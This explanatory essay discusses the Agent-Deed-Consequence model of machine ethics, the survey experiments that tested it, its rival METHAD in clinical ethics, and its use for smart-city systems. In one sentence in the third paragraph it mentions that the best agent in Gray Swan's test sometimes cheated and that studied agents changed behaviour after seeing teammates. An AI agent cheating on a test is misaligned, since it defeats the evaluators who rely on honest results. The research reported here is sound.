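A year after the 2022 paper, its co-author Joseph Lyons, with Kerianne Hobbs, Steve Rogers and Scott Clouse, argued against describing AI as ethical. They warned that the label may encourage "a dangerous, unrealistic expectation" that training can guarantee ethical behaviour, and can suggest that the machine bears the responsibility. They would instead apply ethical standards to how people develop, test and use AI. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) similarly argue that an ethical AI may be practically impossible to design, but that using AI ethically is feasible. They consider ethics an emergent property of human–AI teams, one that members gain only as parts of a larger system.

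Lyons and colleagues still support research on machine ethics. Their recommendations include teaching developers ethics, documenting training data, training people together with the AI, and run time assurance, in which a separate safety system monitors a complex program and changes its output when necessary. One such system on F-16 fighter jets takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and has saved 13 pilots. On a rescue robot, a monitor could block any amputation that a conscious person had refused, however high its M. This would add the firm limit that a weighted sum lacks. But it would work only for limits that engineers can specify precisely, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that encoding an ethical theory that precisely is hard.

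Part of their argument is weaker now because it relied on AI's poor grasp of context, which has improved a great deal since 2023. Their warning about guarantees has held up better, since even the best agent in Gray Swan's test sometimes cheated, and the agents Vaid studied behaved differently after seeing what their teammates did.

The 2022 paper partly answers this by stating that, with a human supervisor, responsibility "always remains somewhat human" even after people delegate it to AI. The formula scores actions, and a team can use it without believing that its robot is virtuous. Used this way, it is compatible with the responsible use that Lyons came to favour. But the paper also treats supervision as temporary and predicts that public support will eventually require "autonomous moral agents". And as long as A rates the robot's character, the formula encourages the expectation that Lyons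 and colleagues warn about.

Only the parts of the proposal that don't require the machine to have a character hold up. People can still set the weights openly, rate Deeds and Consequences, and use the totals to review what the robot did. Obedience and honesty can count under the Deed, as duties that can sometimes be outweighed. Tests of past conduct can help a team decide whether to deploy a particular AI. People can then use the Agent rating once again to assess human intentions, including those of the person who gives the robot its orders.

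## How far the model reaches beyond driving

Nothing in the ADC model is specific to collapsed buildings, and its supporters have offered it for self-driving cars, carebots, clinical ethics and city services. Daniel Shussett, a postdoctoral researcher at NC State, thinks it can address "the full scope of ethical questions" that smart-city technologies raise, according to NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically*. The argument for such a general framework runs roughly as follows:

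1. People judge an act by its Agent, Deed and Consequence.
2. They do so in all sorts of settings.
3. A machine can compute the three components separately.
4. So the three components should guide machines in any setting.

### A lie, a hijacking and a dose of speed

Dubljević and colleagues ran the first direct test of the model in 2018, with paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wrote eight versions of each of two short stories, varying whether the person's character, the act and the outcome were good or bad.

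In the low-stakes story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. Depending on the version, the man has been loyal to his wife or has cheated on her, and he tells her what the doctor suspects or lies. Two weeks later, either he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms. In the high-stakes story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the passengers or to get the jewels. He calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the other people on board live or die.

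Participants rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 to 10. In the first experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. Telling the truth instead of lying raised the rating by 4.4 points on average, a loyal character by 1.9 and a good outcome by 0.5. In the second experiment, 786 people read one version of each story. The three factors kept the same order in the syphilis story (4.2, 2.1 and 1.2 points), but in the hijacking story the outcome mattered most, at 2.9 points, followed by the act at 1.5 and the character at 0.5.

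The next test, reported in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (Sattler, Dubljević and Racine, 2023), used an office scenario. The participants were 1,349 employed people from a panel that represents German households. They read about Alexandra, who is known as either dedicated or lazy. Before a day of teamwork for a struggling company, she either studies the relevant documents or takes a small dose of the illegal amphetamine speed. Her group's ideas then turn out much better or much worse than the other groups'. Measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, the Deed had an effect of 1.17, the Consequence 0.42 and the Agent 0.16.

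All three components therefore affected moral judgment in all three stories, which is good evidence for the model's basic claim. Their order of importance is much less stable. The 2022 rescue example gives the Consequence the largest weight, and the hijacking story partly supports this. If each component's weight were its share of the total effect, the weights in the hijacking story would be 0.1 for the Agent, 0.3 for the Deed and 0.6 for the Consequence. An office assistant that used those numbers would give far more weight to the Consequence than the German employees did.

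However, these effects don't directly measure how much weight people give each component, because they also depend on how strongly each story varies that component. The difference between five people living and dying is much larger than the difference between a dedicated colleague and a lazy one. The 2018 experiments also include only one high-stakes story, and it differs from the syphilis story in many ways besides the stakes.

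In driving, the model's three components rank in yet another order of influence. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, tested 457 professional ethicists on ordinary traffic scenes. The driver's character had the largest effect on their judgments. Obeying traffic rules had no overall effect, because ethicists who watched videos preferred drivers who obeyed, while those who read descriptions preferred drivers who didn't.

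Each component has thus mattered most in at least one setting. A general algorithm would need to recognise its setting and adjust its weights to match, but the 2022 formula leaves both to whoever sets the weights.

The moral theories people endorse are also a poor guide to the weights. Dubljević and colleagues asked the 786 participants how much intentions, duties and outcomes mattered to them in general. In the hijacking story, those who cared more about outcomes reacted more strongly to the outcome, as expected, but so did those who cared more about duties. The effect for duties was small and didn't appear in the syphilis story. Still, a programmer who gave the Deed more weight to suit people who care more about duties might be following the theory those people endorse instead of the judgments they make.

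All of these stories describe a human's actions. People judge machines by somewhat different standards, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments with a robot in Alexandra's place before applying the results to an AI teammate.

### When nothing makes up for the deed

The same data allow a harder test. The model predicts a positive judgment when a good person does something bad and it turns out well, as with the nurse who lies. The table shows the average ratings for this pattern, calculated from the coefficients of the published regression models, next to the ratings when all three components are bad or all are good.

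| Story | Bad Deed | All three bad | Only the Deed bad | All three good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Crippling the thief | 4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Syphilis (second experiment) | Lying to his wife | 1.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Work team | Taking speed | 2.6 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

The midpoint of the scale is 5.5, so the prediction holds for the hijacking and fails for the other two. People give the loyal husband some credit for his character and the harmless outcome, but once Alexandra has taken speed, neither her dedication nor her group's success makes a significant difference to how acceptable they find her conduct. Sattler and colleagues suggest that people may see the success as undeserved and think the drug taints whatever she intended.

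In the teamwork study, no fixed set of weights can reproduce Alexandra's ratings. In a weighted sum, a good outcome adds the same amount whatever else is true, but in the fitted model it adds about 2.4 points if she studied the documents and 0.1 if she took speed. A simple sum is a decent approximation for the 2018 stories. It explains 47 per cent of the variation in ratings for syphilis and 34 per cent for the hijacking, and letting the components affect one another raises these figures only to 51 and 35 per cent.

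Sattler and colleagues also asked whether people would want to work with Alexandra. The Deed again had the largest effect (0.90), but the Consequence came closer to it (0.66). Even when she had taken speed, a good result made people somewhat more willing to work with her, but no more accepting of her conduct. This complicates the hope, expressed in the 2022 paper, that people will adopt or reject AI teammates based on how those teammates handle moral dilemmas. A rescue crew might disapprove of what a robot does and still want it on the team because it finds survivors.

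### Taking the components apart

The claim that a machine can compute the components separately depends partly on whether people keep them separate. In the 2018 pretests, some participants did not. They used the Deed to revise their view of the Agent, reasoning that the loyal husband who lied had perhaps been loyal only because he never had a chance to cheat. A program that rated character first and the act afterwards would miss this inference unless somebody built it in.

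Dubljević and colleagues also filtered the stories. They drafted seven, dropped one as implausible and two as unclear, and excluded two more because the manipulation checks failed, meaning that the good and bad versions did not reliably produce different ratings of the components they were supposed to vary. This is sensible in an experiment, which needs clean materials. But the evidence therefore comes from two stories in which the components were easy to tell apart, while hospitals also have to treat patients whose cases are muddled.

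For some purposes, the model's three parts need only be roughly separated. *Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on the social side of improving mental performance, uses the model to group open questions: who the users are, what they do and what comes of it. Overlap between the groups does little harm there, but it is a much bigger problem for an algorithm that has to produce three numbers and act on them.

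### METHAD and the comparison nobody has run

In medicine, the model has a direct rival in METHAD, a clinical ethics program described in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022). METHAD is based on the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy and being just. The pilot version leaves out justice.

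Staff enter 20 details of a case, such as whether the patient can consent and how the treatment would affect life expectancy. These feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for a concept people can name, such as autonomy. Each node adds up the weighted values it receives and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle, and the last node's value is the advice, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts from random guesses, keeps those that come closest to the ethicists' solutions, and combines and varies them over many generations.

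Coin and Dubljević report that METHAD agreed with ethicists in 92 per cent of the cases used to train it and 75 per cent of the test cases. The test figure is the relevant one for new patients. Agreement with ethicists doesn't prove that METHAD is right, but it is at least a measurable standard.

Coin and Dubljević object that METHAD relies on a single approach to bioethics and that its numerical inputs are subjective, so two users could get different advice about the same patient. They also think it counts outcomes twice, as benefit and as harm, and leaves out the fairness considerations that belong to justice. They suspect this imbalance adds to a bias towards treatment.

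The complaint about METHAD's focus on outcomes seems fair, since two of its three remaining principles are largely about how the patient fares. The complaint about subjective inputs applies at least as much to the ADC formula, whose ratings the 2022 paper calls arbitrary. METHAD also treats autonomy as a separate consideration, whereas in the ADC rescue example the survivor's consent to an amputation doesn't change the Deed rating.

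Coin and Dubljević report no comparable test. They cite the survey experiments, but those measure how people judge stories, not whether a program can rate a new case. They say people from different cultures would first have to agree on how to rate the components in realistic audiovisual scenes. After that, they would consider building the model into fuzzy cognitive maps, the technique METHAD uses.

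Lozano outlines how somebody might build such a system. Designers would write many scenarios that vary the Agent, Deed and Consequence. Experts would score each component independently, give reasons, and then meet to discuss the cases. Programmers would train the system on the results, and experts would review its recommendations. If the designers set aside some of the scored cases for testing, they could compare the system's result with METHAD's 75 per cent. Without such a result, the argument that the ADC model suits medicine better rests on its broader list of considerations, which is a reason to try the model but doesn't show that it works.

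### Rules for a city

Shussett and Dubljević apply the model to smart cities in "Applying the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) Model to Smart City Ethics", published in the journal *Algorithms* in October 2025. A smart city automates some of its services, for instance by using sensors to control traffic lights or by sending police when microphones pick up a possible gunshot. The paper restates the ADC model in deontic logic, the branch of symbolic logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*). Using deontic logic doesn't commit anyone to deontology, because it can also express rules based on consequences, such as "It is obligatory to do whatever saves most lives."

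Dubljević's example in the NC State release is a system that manages traffic. If an ambulance approaches with its emergency lights flashing, the system should change the signals to let it through. If an ordinary driver makes the same request by putting flashing lights on the roof to get through traffic faster, the system should refuse because the request isn't legitimate.

A weighted sum would treat the two requests differently only in degree. Suppose the driver with the false lights is rushing a badly injured friend to hospital. The good intention and the life at stake could outweigh the deception, and the car would get a green light. A rule that forbids priority for unauthorised vehicles would deny the car priority regardless of the scores. A city has good reason to want such a rule, because many drivers would soon claim emergencies if the system weighed their reasons, but the rule also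 means that the injured friend may die while the car waits at a red light.

Rules could also set the firm limits that the formula lacks, but people have to write them, because the logic doesn't supply them, and decide what happens when two rules conflict. If a pedestrian is still on the crossing when the ambulance arrives, the system has one duty to clear the way and another to protect the pedestrian. A weighted sum would at least produce an answer, while a set of rules would need a further rule about which duty gives way.

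Meier and colleagues considered methods based on logical rules for METHAD but decided against them. They argued that such methods treat statements as either true or false, while clinical cases need finer distinctions, and that covering all the interacting factors in a case would take a very long list of convoluted rules. Rules may suit traffic signals better than hospital ethics, because whether an ambulance is authorised has a yes-or-no answer.

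Even then, the system has to identify which vehicle is the ambulance, and it can't rely on flashing lights because both vehicles have them. The gunshot detector has the same problem: a rule about when to send armed police works only as well as the system can distinguish a gunshot from a firework. Dubljević asks whether it is reasonable to send a SWAT team to a business when the noise turns out to have been something else. The ambulance example is an illustration rather than a test result, since testing a variety of scenarios in simulations was the researchers' next step in October 2025.

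### What sort of character a city has

Shussett and Dubljević also treat smart cities and human–AI teams as group agents, meaning that the group as a whole acts and can be held responsible for what it does. This would help assign responsibility for decisions that no single member made, but it also raises the question of what the Agent component would measure in a group.

The philosopher Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with Philip Pettit, counts something as an agent if it has a view of how the world is and goals, and can act on both. A group can meet these conditions through its procedures, and its views needn't match those of its members. Suppose a firefighter, a medic and a robot agree to search further only if the passage is safe and there are survivors beyond it. The firefighter believes both. The medic believes only that the passage is safe, and the robot only that there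 are survivors. If the team votes on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the search continues. If it votes directly on whether to continue, the medic and the robot vote to stop, and the search ends.

On this view, a team's character plausibly lies in how its procedures work, including whether it listens to a dissenting member, checks its sensors and admits mistakes. Averaging the members' characters wouldn't capture this, because a city department could routinely hide its errors even if most of its staff were honest. Auditors can examine procedures, so assessing them is more practical than asking whether a robot is virtuous.

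Judging a city's character by its procedures doesn't help much with choosing an action, because those procedures, like a robot's lasting character, are the same whichever option it picks. The intention and standing of the driver making the request distinguish the ambulance from the impostor. A framework that treats the city as an agent therefore needs to specify whether it is rating the city's character or the driver's.

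### From how people judge to how machines should act

Even if people everywhere judged by the model's three components and a machine could compute each one, it wouldn't follow that machines ought to be guided by them. Lozano objects to this step from descriptive premises to a prescriptive conclusion.

Dubljević has long presented the model as an account of how people should make moral judgments, as well as how they do. The abstract of his 2019 talk on artificial morality, in the UNC Philosophy Department's *Ethics Around the Table*, calls it "a promising descriptive and normative account". The abstract of his 2020 paper on vehicles, reprinted in NC State's *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don’t Address*, repeats the phrase. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine gave one reason for the normative claim in 2018. They regard using all three components as a hallmark of sound moral judgment,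 and point out that some people with frontal lobe damage seem to judge mainly by consequences, with aberrant results.

That comparison gives some reason to distrust a machine that ignores intentions and duties altogether. It is less useful for deciding how much weight a machine should give each component. People with healthy brains weighted the components very differently in the syphilis story than in the hijacking, and both weightings are compatible with sound judgment in this sense.

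Lozano's demand that those affected deliberate comes from discourse ethics, which the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected approves or could approve of it as participants in a discussion. They must be free to take part, question any claim and state their own needs, and the outcome should depend only on the better argument. Lozano therefore prefers systems that help clinicians and patients think a case through to systems that steer them to a fixed answer, as a formula that ranks the options and picks the top one does.

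Coin and Dubljević would rely instead on their tests with stakeholder groups, run in several languages and with audiovisual scenes as well as text. This would improve the evidence a good deal. Ethicists who read about traffic responded differently from those who watched it, which shows how much the format can matter. But people who answer a survey never hear one another. Even if most of them accepted amputating without consent, those who didn't would have no chance to explain why or to change anyone's mind.

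Lozano's procedure has a similar gap, since experts, not patients, score and discuss his scenarios. He says elsewhere that those affected should take part in planning and developing such systems, and it would be easy to invite them to the scoring meetings. Former patients, relatives and rescue workers could debate consent long before a building collapsed, and might well propose a rule instead of a weight. Full agreement is unlikely, though, and the people trapped in a particular collapse won't have been at the meeting. Habermas's "could meet" allows for absent people, but someone else still has to guess what they would have accepted.
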